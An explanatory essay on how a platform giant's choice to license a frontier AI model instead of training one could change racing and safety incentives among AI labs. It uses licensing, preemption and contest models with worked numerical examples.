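# When a platform giant licenses the leading AI model instead of building one: effects on the race among frontier labs

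## The question and the background it needs

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near that level; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training such a model takes enormous computing capacity. Some of the largest technology firms could afford to do it but have at times licensed a model from whichever lab was ahead instead.

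Suppose four firms have the money, chips and staff to train a frontier model. One of them, which makes the software on a billion phones, announces that it will not train a model. Instead, it will test the other three firms' models in a year and license the best. Those three must decide how much to spend, how soon to release, and how long to test for dangerous behaviour before release. They have one fewer rival, but they also have a very large customer to compete for, and perhaps only one of them can win it. Do they speed up or slow down?

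The answer matters for safety as well as profits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Anything that changes the reward for speed may therefore change how carefully labs work.

### What labs sell and what platforms control

Labs mostly sell access to their models. A customer's software sends requests to the model over the internet, and the customer pays by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some sales go through intermediaries. Developers can reach Anthropic's Claude directly or through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, according to the investor research site Sacra. Labs also sell subscriptions to individuals, but businesses bring in an estimated 80% or so of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the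 Punch*.

Leads in this market are short. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, finds that the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale shows that more than 80% of its current revenue comes from models six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A lab in that position has strong reasons to hurry even if no phone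 maker wants to license its model, so the effect of a single licence is hard to isolate.

A platform giant is a large firm that controls a channel to users, such as a phone system, an office suite or a cloud service. It decides which model answers by default when someone presses the assistant button, and most people never change the setting. The OECD counts default positions, exclusive distribution and bundling among the ways firms could close off the market for AI applications. To a lab, a platform giant is therefore both a customer and a gatekeeper to other customers. Google is both a lab and a platform giant, since it trains the Gemini models and controls Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones.

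### Building, copying and licensing

A platform giant that wants a good model in its products can build one, copy one, or license one. Building means paying for all the training, including failed attempts, but no supplier can withdraw the resulting model. Copying means waiting to see which methods work, hiring people who know them, and reproducing the result more cheaply some months later. One form of copying is distillation, which means training a smaller or newer model on the outputs of a stronger one. Licensing means paying a lab to use its finished model. This is the quickest route and requires no frontier training, but the platform then depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor.

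A fast follower is a firm that lets others reach the frontier first and matches them soon after, by whatever route. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has described his company's approach as playing a "tight second". An abstaining licensee is a fast follower that does not train frontier models and instead licenses one from a lab that does. The distinction matters to the leading labs because a fast follower with its own large training runs is a few months behind and could overtake them, whereas an abstaining licensee would first have to assemble the staff and computing capacity it chose to do without.

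A company can have good commercial reasons to wait. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list several: a latecomer can free-ride on the front-runner's research, knows more about what customers want, and faces less uncertainty about regulation. They add that if moving first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when firms deploy risky AI. They find that firms deploy too early where the first mover gains a lot, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, and then fewer enter than would maximise the firms' joint profits. So a platform giant may license a model simply because that is the cheaper way to get a good one, and not out of any concern about racing.

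### Three kinds of deal

News reports tend to call all of these arrangements "partnerships", although the money moves in different directions.

When a platform licenses a model, it pays the lab. The leading example is Apple's licence of Google's Gemini for Siri. Bloomberg put the price on the order of $1 billion a year, according to Axios' *Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter*.

In a default placement deal, the supplier pays the platform to make its service the one a device uses unless the user changes it. Google has for years paid Apple billions of dollars annually to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, so each company has both paid the other and been paid by it.

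When a platform invests in exchange for access, it buys a stake in a lab, and the lab supplies its models through the platform's cloud. Much of the money may return to the platform as payment for computing. According to the website Parameter, Amazon initially invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic plans to spend nearly $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over a decade.

These differences affect how hard labs race. A lab collects a payment for its model only if the platform picks it. Default placement brings a lab users, but the lab has to bid for it, and if several labs bid, the platform captures a good part of the placement's value. An investment arrives earlier, before anyone knows which lab will lead, so it adds to what a lab can spend. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the effect of such added resources in a model where firms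 divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the paper's model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, but beyond a critical number of firms they make it riskier.

### How to tell whether labs are racing

A lab is racing when it spends more on capability, develops it faster or takes less care because a rival might get there first. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) defines racing more sharply, as developing at maximum speed at every stage. That definition works in a model, but nobody outside a lab knows the lab's maximum speed. Outsiders can more easily check total spending across all labs, each lab's spending, the time between releases of major models, and the time and staff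 that labs give to safety work before a release.

The word "because" in the definition is hard to apply, since a lab may spend more simply because its customers want more. The test is whether the lab would ease off if its rivals did, and some lab leaders have answered that question in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it. He replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and separates two situations. When the danger is small relative to the profit from a better model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, but when the danger is large, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops too.

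The four measures can also give conflicting results. In an invented example, four firms would each spend $10 billion a year on training, or $40 billion in all. If one withdraws and offers a licence, and the other three each raise their budgets to $12 billion to win it, total spending falls by a tenth while spending per lab rises by a fifth. The total would exceed $40 billion only if each remaining lab spent more than about $13.3 billion. Whether the race has eased or intensified therefore depends on whether the concern is the overall pace of chip buying or the pressure inside each lab.

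The same split appears in formal work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its computing capacity to put into capability research. The main version assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. In this version, going from four labs to three cuts each lab's research share from 95% to 50%. A second version assumes that every lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Competitive pressure on each lab is then highest with three labs, so going from four to three slightly raises the pressure on those that remain, even though the total risk falls. The percentages are illustrative, but the two versions disagree because they make different assumptions about how danger depends on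 the number of labs, which no one can yet measure.

Safety work is also an unreliable measure of the race, because it can increase while the race speeds up. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety effort rises from 5% to 25% of computing capacity, the labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the difference from the capacity that serves customers. The modelled probability of catastrophe still drops from 75% to about 54%. Total spending can mislead as well. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed without changing the industry's total budget.

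### Two arguments about abstention

Abstention may ease the race because the other labs have one fewer firm to outrun and the industry does not pay for a fourth attempt at much the same model. Each lab races partly because the others do. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms might race towards a prize with negative expected value: "Because other firms are racing." Removing one firm therefore gives the rest a little less reason to race, but the effect could be small. When one of Gan's three labs all but stops its capability research, the other two slow theirs only from 50% to 35%. Hassabis, too, was answering a question about every competitor pausing, whereas an abstaining licensee leaves several labs still competing.

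The opposing argument is that by not building a model, the platform opens its users to competition among the labs. Had it built its own, the labs would largely have been unable to reach those users. Once it promises to license, the users go to whichever lab is ahead when it chooses, so a small lead can decide a large contract. A larger prize makes labs race harder in Gan's model, although the prize there is commercial leadership in general, not a licence. Much also depends on how the platform chooses. Apple and Google said in a joint statement that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models, a standard that rewards capability. A platform that chose on reliability or safety testing would give labs a reason to compete on those instead. The argument's weak point is the size of the fee. Around $1 billion a year is small compared with the $660 billion that the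 five largest American technology firms will invest in 2026, according to a forecast the OECD cites. If a licence does drive labs to race, the users and standing that come with it probably motivate them more than the fee.

Both arguments can be right about the same deal, because the first is mainly about how many labs compete and the second about how much effort each one makes. Economists have modeled versions of both in studies of licensing between rivals and contests for a prize.

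### Five questions for each deal

Which effect is stronger depends on terms that differ from one contract to the next. Five questions bring them out.

1. Who pays whom? The direction of payment shows whether a lab earns money from winning, gives some of it up to win, or receives capital in advance.

2. Is the deal exclusive? If only one lab can supply the platform, coming second is worth nothing. If several can, a lab slightly behind still has something to sell. A source told Axios that Apple's Gemini agreement is not exclusive.

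3. How easily can the platform switch? A long contract, or software that engineers have built closely around one model, concentrates the competition before the signing and may calm it afterwards. A platform that can move to another lab every few months keeps the competition going. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of race, one to stay ahead with no finishing line, as a real possibility for AI in general.

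4. May the platform build its own model? If it may, its abstention could be temporary, and the lab that supplies it may be training a future rival. In June 2026 Apple presented models that it had developed together with Google on Gemini technology, as Charlton (2026), in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, reported, so the line between licensing and building is not always clean.

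5. What did the losing labs do next? They might speed up, look for another platform, build a channel to users of their own, or carry on as before. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to watch for the first: in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Those were people in a simplified game, however, and a real lab that hurries after losing a contract may have planned to hurry anyway. The useful comparison is with its own earlier pace and with labs that had no stake in the deal.

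## Why a firm may prefer to let a rival invent first: the Katz and Shapiro model

A firm has less reason to hurry to develop a new technology if it expects to be able to use it even if a rival develops it first. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) model a race between two firms that can each develop the same innovation. Once one has developed it, the other may license or copy it. Katz and Shapiro find that when a firm can profit from its rival's discovery in this way, the conventional results about research rivalry need not hold.

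### Two incentives

In the model, either firm can develop the innovation at any date by paying a one-off cost. The cost falls over time, so a firm that waits pays less but goes without the innovation for longer. Only one firm needs to pay it. The other then keeps its old product, licenses the innovation or copies it.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two identical firms. Let *B* be what each earns per year before the innovation, *W* what the winner earns per year afterwards, and *L* what the loser earns per year afterwards, with any licence fee already counted in *W* and *L*. Each firm then has two incentives:

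- The stand-alone incentive is *S* = *W* − *B*, the gain from having the innovation compared with nobody having it.
- The preemption incentive is *P* = *W* − *L*, the gain from developing it compared with the rival developing it.

Subtracting *P* from *S* gives *S* − *P* = *L* − *B*. *S* is therefore larger than *P* if the rival's success helps the firm, and smaller if it hurts the firm.

The stand-alone incentive determines when a firm would develop if it did not fear being beaten. Each year of delay costs the firm *S* in profit but saves it a year's interest on the development cost, plus any fall in that cost during the year. The firm goes ahead when the saving drops to *S*.

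Going first becomes better than going second once the development cost, *K*, falls below *P*/*r*, where *r* is the interest rate and *P* = *W* − *L* is the preemption incentive. A permanent yearly profit of *W* is worth *W*/*r*, so the firm that develops ends up with *W*/*r* − *K* and its rival with *L*/*r*.

If going first becomes attractive before the stand-alone date, the firms race. Neither can safely wait for the date it would choose on its own, because its rival would innovate just before then. If the stand-alone date comes earlier, then for a time each firm wants the innovation to exist but would rather the other paid for it. Economists call this a waiting game or a war of attrition.

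### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose each firm earns 10 a year before the innovation. Without licensing, the winner then earns 16 and the loser 6, because the winner takes some of the loser's customers. With licensing, the winner earns 17 and the loser 12. The interest rate is 20%, and the development cost starts at 60 and falls by 5% a year.

| | No licence | Licence |
|---|---|---|
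| Winner's yearly profit | 16 | 17 |
| Loser's yearly profit | 6 | 12 |
| Stand-alone incentive | 6 | 7 |
| Preemption incentive | 10 | 5 |
| Cost at which a firm would develop if it did not fear its rival | 24 (year 18.3) | 28 (year 15.2) |
| Cost below which going first beats going second | 50 (year 3.6) | 25 (year 17.5) |

Without a licence, each firm would like to wait until year 18, when development costs only 24. But if one firm plans to develop in year 18, the other does better by moving slightly earlier, and the first then does better by moving earlier still. This continues back to year 3.6, when development costs 50 and going first is no better than going second. The winner pays 50 for an extra 6 a year, which is worth 30, so it loses 20. The other firm loses 4 a year, which is also worth 20. The race therefore moves the innovation from year 18 to year 3.6 and leaves both firms poorer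 than if neither had developed it.

With a licence, neither firm wants to develop before year 15.2. At that point the developer would pay 28 for gains worth 35, a net gain of 7. The other firm would gain 2 a year, worth 10, without paying for any development. Each therefore hopes the other will go first, and they may hold out until year 17.5, when the cost has fallen far enough to make going first the better role. Licensing removes the rush to develop, but the innovation still arrives a little sooner than a firm without a licensing option would choose if it faced no threat from a rival.

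How the firms split the gains from licensing matters a lot in real deals. In the example, licensing raises their combined profit from 22 to 29, and the loser gets 6 of the extra 7. If the winner took 6 instead, it would earn 22 and the loser 7. The preemption incentive would then rise to 15, and one of the firms would develop at once. A licence calms this race only if its terms leave the licensee better off than it was before the innovation, which here means an income above 10. A high enough fee would make the race more intense than it would be with no licence.

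The other is the speed at which costs fall. If the development cost fell by 20% a year instead of 5%, a firm with a licensing option and no fear of its rival would wait until the cost reached 17.5, in about year 6. But going first would already be better than going second when the cost reached 25, in about year 4, so the firms would still race, although much less hard than without a licence. A waiting game therefore requires slowly falling costs as well as a stand-alone incentive larger than the preemption incentive. In AI, development costs are probably falling too fast for this. The OECD reports a steep fall in customer prices, not development costs, but this suggests that the cost of reaching a given level of capability has also dropped fast.

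### Which firm develops what

In the model, one firm may be the industry leader, with more customers or lower costs than its rival. Katz and Shapiro find that leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

If a minor improvement saves a small amount on every unit sold, a leader that sells 90 units gains nine times as much from it as a rival that sells 10, so the leader has more reason to pay for it. A major innovation can change every firm's position in the market. Suppose the leader earns 15 and the smaller firm earns 5, but each would earn 12 after a major innovation that anyone can copy. The leader would lose 3 and the smaller firm would gain 7, so the smaller firm develops it. If nobody could copy the innovation, the leader would risk being displaced by it and would have a strong reason to develop it first.

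This finding applies only partly to a phone maker that licenses a model, because the phone maker may lead in phones while trailing in AI, and the lab that supplies it does not sell phones. The condition about copying still applies. A large firm with a good position can leave a major innovation to others if it expects to obtain the result on acceptable terms.

Sometimes no such terms are available. In an earlier model, presented in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) looked at two producers after one had made a discovery. They found that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations to each other but not major ones, because the owner of a major innovation earns more by keeping it from its competitor. Labs and platform giants compete less directly than two makers of the same product, which is presumably one reason labs agree to license their best models to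 platforms. If the platform is building a rival assistant, the lab again has a reason to refuse.

### Racing when the loser gets nothing

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the standard model of a preemption race two years before Katz and Shapiro's paper on research rivalry. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, compares it with Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, which they were responding to. In both models, a new technology already exists, its price is falling, and each of two firms must choose when to buy it. The first firm to adopt takes business from the other, whose profit drops below its starting level until the second firm also adopts.

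Reinganum assumed that each firm commits to an adoption date at the start, in which case one firm adopts early, the other adopts later, and the early adopter earns more. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms watch each other and revise their plans. The firm due to adopt second then has no reason to accept the lower profit, so it moves its date earlier, and its rival does the same. This continues until the first adopter moves so early, and pays so much, that the two firms earn the same. The threat of preemption therefore eliminates the advantage of being first, as in the worked example without a licence.

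Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception when the gain from preemption is small enough. Both firms may then hold back and adopt together at a late date, which suits them better. Hendricks's *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* adds uncertainty about whether the rival can innovate. In that model, firms always realise some of the benefit of delay, and the race no longer equalises their returns. A public promise not to train a frontier model might have a similar effect between two firms, since a firm that has given up the means to go first poses little threat.

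The important difference between the two models is that in Fudenberg and Tirole's, the second firm gets nothing from the first adopter and has to fund its own adoption. A lab whose competitor has just released a better model is in roughly that position. A platform with a licence is closer to the loser in Katz and Shapiro's model, which can benefit from the winner's invention.

### Licensing to keep a rival out of research

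In the worked example, the licence came after the innovation. Gallini (1984) argues in *Deterrence by market sharing* that a leader can also offer one beforehand to stop a rival from starting its own research. The leader gives up part of its market, and the rival no longer has a reason to look for something better.

Suppose a leader's technology will earn it 100 in total. A rival can spend 30 on research that has an even chance of producing a superior product. If the research succeeds, the rival earns 80 and the leader only 20. If it fails, the leader keeps its 100. On average the leader earns 60 and the rival earns 40, or 10 after paying for the research. Now suppose the leader offers a licence under which it earns 70 and the rival 25, so both are better off. The rival could still do the research, but success would now raise its income only from 25 to 80. An even chance of gaining 55 is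 worth 27.5, less than the 30 the research costs, so the rival doesn't do it.

If the licence were worth only 15 to the rival, the rival would accept it and still do the research, because an even chance of gaining another 65 is worth more than the 30 it would spend on research. To deter research in this example, the licence must be worth more than 20 to the rival. A contract can partly serve the same purpose by restricting research directly, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once did. Deterrence is less likely to last if the licensee has a right to build on the licensed model, as Apple does with Gemini.

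The deal is possible because it saves the 30 that the rival would have spent on research. In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) identify two gains from licensing, which are avoiding such inefficient research spending and replacing inefficient production methods. They also find that the option to license encourages research in some two-firm markets, because a firm that may later sell licences has more to gain from a discovery. The same licence can therefore discourage research by the firm that receives it and encourage research by the firm that hopes to sell it. This may be the most useful point in the licensing literature for AI, since the platform giant receives the licence and the lab sells it.

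A licensee does not always stop its own research. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, consider an established firm that can license a successful newcomer's innovation or buy the newcomer. The established firm does some research partly to strengthen its bargaining position. If it could produce a passable version itself, it has a better outside option (what it would get if the talks failed) and can pay less. A platform giant may keep a respectable in-house model programme for the same reason, without ever intending to reach the frontier. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a slow attempt to catch up.

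### How the cost of copying decides between racing and waiting

Copying lets a firm benefit from a rival's innovation without the rival's consent. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) model this in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*. Two identical firms decide when to enter a growing market with uncertain demand. The first to enter pays the cost of innovating, and the other can then enter at the cost of imitating, which may be lower or higher than the cost of innovating.

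The published version, *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019), identifies a critical imitation cost. If imitation costs less than this, both firms want to be second and the product comes late. If it costs more, both want to be first, since the winner can expect a long period alone in the market. The firms' combined expected profit is highest at the critical cost, where they neither rush to be first nor delay to be second.

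In medicine, competitors can copy most drugs cheaply unless a patent prevents it. Vaccines are much harder to copy because they often depend on production details that nobody can work out from the finished product. Similarly, outsiders cannot easily reconstruct an AI lab's training methods from the model it sells, but they can use distillation to train a cheaper model on its outputs.

Fast-growing and volatile demand makes waiting more likely in the Katz and Shapiro model, because the option to delay is worth more when the market may soon be much larger or much smaller. The frontier labs do not wait for somebody else to pay for development, although the model would predict it, given AI's fast growth, great uncertainty and followers that catch up within months. A likely reason is that the Katz and Shapiro model has a single product, while AI has a series of them. A firm that copies the current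 AI model has something to sell just as the next one arrives, and customers pay most for the newest. Anthropic, which depends on its newest models for most of its revenue, could not sustain itself by selling copies of older ones.

Licensing also has a different effect in the 2014 paper, where the possibility of a licence raises the expected value of innovating, so the firms race more. Katz and Shapiro's framework can produce the same result. In the worked example, the licence made the firms race less because most of the gain went to the loser, but when enough of the gain goes to the innovator, they race harder. Licensing can therefore speed up or slow down development, and the fee is the first thing to look at in any particular deal.

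These effects all depend on the firms being fairly well matched. *Strategic R&D with Knowledge Spillovers and Endogenous Time to Complete* (Lukach, Kort and Plasmans, 2007) models two firms that can differ in how efficiently they do research. When the firms are similar, they tend to race if little knowledge leaks between them and to wait for each other if a lot does. When one firm is far more efficient, both a race and a waiting game are unlikely, and the more efficient firm almost always leads at a pace set by its own costs and benefits. If a platform was too weak a competitor to worry the leading labs, this result is a reason to doubt that its withdrawal takes any pressure off them.

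### How often going second has paid

The models show that going second can be profitable. Marketing researchers have argued since the 1980s about how often it has been in practice.

Older studies found that pioneers had an advantage. Many used the Profit Impact of Market Strategy (PIMS) database, in which managers describe their own businesses. Pioneers in it had an average market share of 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that the database covered only surviving businesses, and that 52% of them called themselves pioneers, including direct competitors. Managers of a company that has dominated a market for decades may sincerely but mistakenly believe that it was there first.

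Golder and Tellis used articles and books, written where possible while each market was new. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and in 36 categories they could trace what happened to the first company to sell the product. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed and 11% still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

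Survivor bias explains much of the gap between these figures and the older ones. When Golder and Tellis counted only the pioneers that had survived, the average share rose from 10% to 19%, about halfway to the PIMS figure. They attributed most of the remaining gap to companies wrongly identified as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis's most striking result concerns early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market first began to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Only 8% of them had failed, their average share was 28%, and 53% still led. But Golder and Tellis selected these firms because they had already succeeded, so the figures leave out followers that entered at the same time and failed. The 8% therefore does not measure a fast follower's risk of failure, and the comparison with pioneers has its own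 survivor bias, in favour of going second. The study also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that failed may have earned good profits before failing.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, who set the terms of this debate, are more cautious. In 1988 they traced first-mover advantages to three sources: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching. In 1998 they added network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. They conclude in a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), that none of these guarantees an advantage. They also dispute some of Golder and Tellis's classifications. For example, they regard Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, whereas Golder and Tellis treat it as a late entrant to the copier market, behind 3M. With only 36 cases, a few such classifications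 can noticeably change the results.

The studies that Lieberman and Montgomery review mostly find that pioneers gain market share. Among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, first movers averaged 29.2% of the market, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. The evidence on profit is more mixed. One analysis of the PIMS data found that pioneers earned more for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Some studies find that pioneering hurts a firm's survival, some that it helps and some that it has no effect.

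Imitation has often been quick, but not free. Edwin Mansfield's research, which the chapter also cites, found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs and had duplicated 60% of those innovations within four years. A study of 46 major product innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

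It is a matter of judgement which of these histories AI resembles. Lieberman and Montgomery expect rivals to leapfrog a pioneer easily when technology improves fast and buyers agree on what counts as better. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports this with data on 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. In the 12 categories with data on buyers' tastes, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more to buyers and better where variety mattered more. Frontier models seem to fit Lieberman and Montgomery's description, since most buyers want the more capable model and leads are short. That favours a platform that waits and then picks a supplier. We can infer little from it about a firm that waits and then builds, because the successful late entrants in Golder and Tellis's study committed large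 resources when they entered.

### Two firms, and then several

Katz and Shapiro's model, like nearly all the others discussed here, has only two firms. For AI, this matters more than any detail of the costs. Once one of the two firms decides to wait for a licence, the other has no rival left in the race and can develop at its stand-alone date. With four firms, the other three would still be racing each other.

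Even the theory changes with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that their equal-earnings result holds for two firms but not in general for more. In *Innovation or Imitation?* (Slivko and Theilen, 2011), each firm chooses between doing its own research and copying, and in one possible outcome, some innovate while others imitate. A licensee that does no research of its own can therefore coexist with a group of firms that keep investing heavily.

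The other firms keep racing because they might overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that if a firm that is behind can never jump ahead, a rival's tiny head start can make it drop out at the start. If it can jump ahead, the firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the race ends only when one pulls far enough ahead. Several labs are within months of each other, so there is little reason to expect the rest to give up because a platform giant has.

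The licence also goes to the platform rather than the losing labs, so it does not reduce their incentive to race. The platform gains even though another firm invents first, as in the example where the loser earns 12. A lab that fails to win the contract gets no right to use the winner's model, so it still earns 16 if it wins and 6 if it loses. If the platform's business adds another 3 to the winner's profit and nothing to the loser's, the lab's preemption incentive rises from 10 to 13.

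## One large customer and several racing labs: what contest models predict

Once a platform giant decides to license a model, several labs may compete for its business. Economists study such situations as contests, in which each rival's chance of winning a prize rises with its share of the total effort. The prize is whatever the winner gets that the losers do not. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists competition for a contract among the standard examples, along with lawsuits, lobbying and election campaigns.

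### When one of four racers withdraws

In the simplest contest, a lab that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *Y*). If the prize is worth *V*, the lab expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It keeps spending until the last dollar raises its expected prize by exactly one dollar, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* identical labs, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, so each lab spends

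*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

and all of them together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

As an invented example, suppose four firms race for a prize of $40 billion. One of them, a platform giant, then withdraws and may offer a licence. The formula gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | Prize | Spending per racer | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms race | 40 | 7.5 | 30 |
| One abstains and offers no licence | 40 | 8.9 | 26.7 |
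| One abstains, and the best lab gets a licence worth 5 | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| One abstains, and the best lab gets a licence worth 8 | 48 | 10.7 | 32 |
| One abstains, and three labs share a licence worth 8 equally | 40 | 8.9 | 26.7 |

The withdrawal alone cuts total spending from 30 to 26.7. Each remaining lab spends more than before, because an extra dollar improves its odds more when it has fewer rivals, but together the labs replace only part of what the fourth firm would have spent.

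A licence for the best lab raises spending further. Three labs together spend two-thirds of the prize, so their total returns to the four-racer level of 30 when the prize reaches 45. Total spending therefore exceeds that level only if the licence is worth more than 5. This break-even value does not depend on how much luck there is in the contest, because in Corchón's more general formula, more luck reduces every contestant's spending by the same proportion.

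The more racers there are, the smaller the licence needed to offset one firm's withdrawal. When one of *n* racers leaves, a licence has to raise the prize by a fraction 1/(*n*(*n* − 2)) to restore the old total. That is a third of the prize with three racers, an eighth with four and a fifteenth with five.

A licence has this effect only if a lab must be ahead to win it. If three labs share the 8 equally whatever their ranking, each collects 2.7, but an extra dollar of research earns no more than before, so total spending stays at 26.7. If the platform gave half the money to the best lab and divided the other half equally, the prize would be 44 and total spending 29.3, still slightly less than with four racers.

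However, a platform that used several labs at once and gave more work to the better ones would put as much pressure on them as one that picked a single winner. Corchón points out that the same formula also describes a prize that contestants split in proportion to their effort. The pressure might even be greater when the work is divided this way. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which a prize either went to one winner or was divided according to achievement. The divided prize attracted more contestants and produced more total achievement.

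### When the rivals are not equal

These figures assume that the platform is as good at AI research as the labs. If it had to spend 40% more for the same progress, each lab would put in 8.7 and the platform the equivalent of only 1.2, for a total of 27.3. If the platform then withdrew, the total would fall by only 0.6, and a licence worth 0.9 would offset that. A platform with costs at least 50% higher than the labs' would not enter the race at all, so its promise to stay out would not lower the total, and any licence for the best lab would raise it.

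The formula also assumes that when one contestant leaves, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Corchón considers this debatable and gives the example of a three-team league. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their matches against each other, but half the time it loses so many points to Team 3 that Team 2 wins the league. Without Team 3, Team 1 would always win. Similarly, a phone maker's withdrawal might mostly help the one lab that had been competing with it for consumers. If that lab then pulled well ahead, the others might see less reason to spend.

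Research on tournaments partly supports the prediction that fewer rivals means more effort from each. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) models a sponsor that offers a fixed prize for the best innovation, and finds that each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows. But in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 people randomly assigned to groups in 755 software contests, and found that although most did worse when they faced more rivals, the most skilled did better. Frontier labs have already outlasted many weaker competitors, so they may be more like the most skilled contestants. If so, each might put in less effort when a strong rival withdraws.

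### What the winning lab can charge

In practice the licence fee isn't fixed, as assumed so far, but depends on how far ahead the winner is. Suppose the best model is worth 10 to the platform, the second best is worth 8, and running either costs nothing. The runner-up would rather supply its model for almost nothing than lose the customer, so the platform could gain almost 8 by choosing it. The best lab has to leave the platform at least as well off, so it can charge at most 2.

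The fee is low, but it rises by the full amount of any increase in the winner's lead. If the best lab raises the value of its model from 10 to 11 while the runner-up stays at 8, it can charge 3 instead of 2. If the best lab stays at 10 and the runner-up improves from 8 to 9, the runner-up still earns nothing, and the winner's fee falls to 1. If the runner-up jumps to 11 instead, it takes the contract and can charge 1.

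If the platform could instead deal with only one lab and split the value with it evenly, the lab would receive 5 for a model worth 10, but only another 0.5 for improving the model to 11. It would earn more than the winner of a competition but have half as much to gain from improving. A licence with a small fee may therefore still have a large effect on the race.

The amount still affects how much a lab spends on the race as a whole. In the four-firm example, a fee of 2 with no other benefits would raise the prize to only 42. The three remaining labs would then spend 28 in total, compared with 30 before the platform withdrew. For total spending to return to 30, the licence would also have to bring the winner 3 in users, data or reputation.

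An in-house model lowers the fee only if it is better than the runner-up lab's model. An in-house model worth 9 to the platform would cut the fee from 2 to 1, while one worth 6 would make no difference as long as another lab offered 8. A platform gains less bargaining power from its own research when several labs are close together than when it faces a single supplier.

Economists have recommended something similar to buyers who want an innovation. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, consider a buyer that cannot prove in court how hard a supplier worked or how good the result is. According to *Innovation Contests*, each supplier in their model pays for quality before offering it at a price, and the supplier whose offer leaves the buyer with the largest surplus wins. Che and Gale find that, among a large class of contests, the best one for the buyer invites just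 two suppliers and handicaps the stronger one, if there is one. In the example above, the platform could subtract 1 from the value of the leader's model when comparing offers. The leader could then charge only 1, and the runner-up would need less improvement to catch up.

This matters for safety because a platform that does no research itself still has a stake in the race. It gets better models at lower prices when the labs stay close together and keep trying to overtake each other. But the theory only partly applies to frontier labs. Che and Gale assume that suppliers cannot profit by selling the innovation to anyone else, whereas a lab sells its model to thousands of customers. So a platform that invited two labs to bid would not stop a third from training a model.

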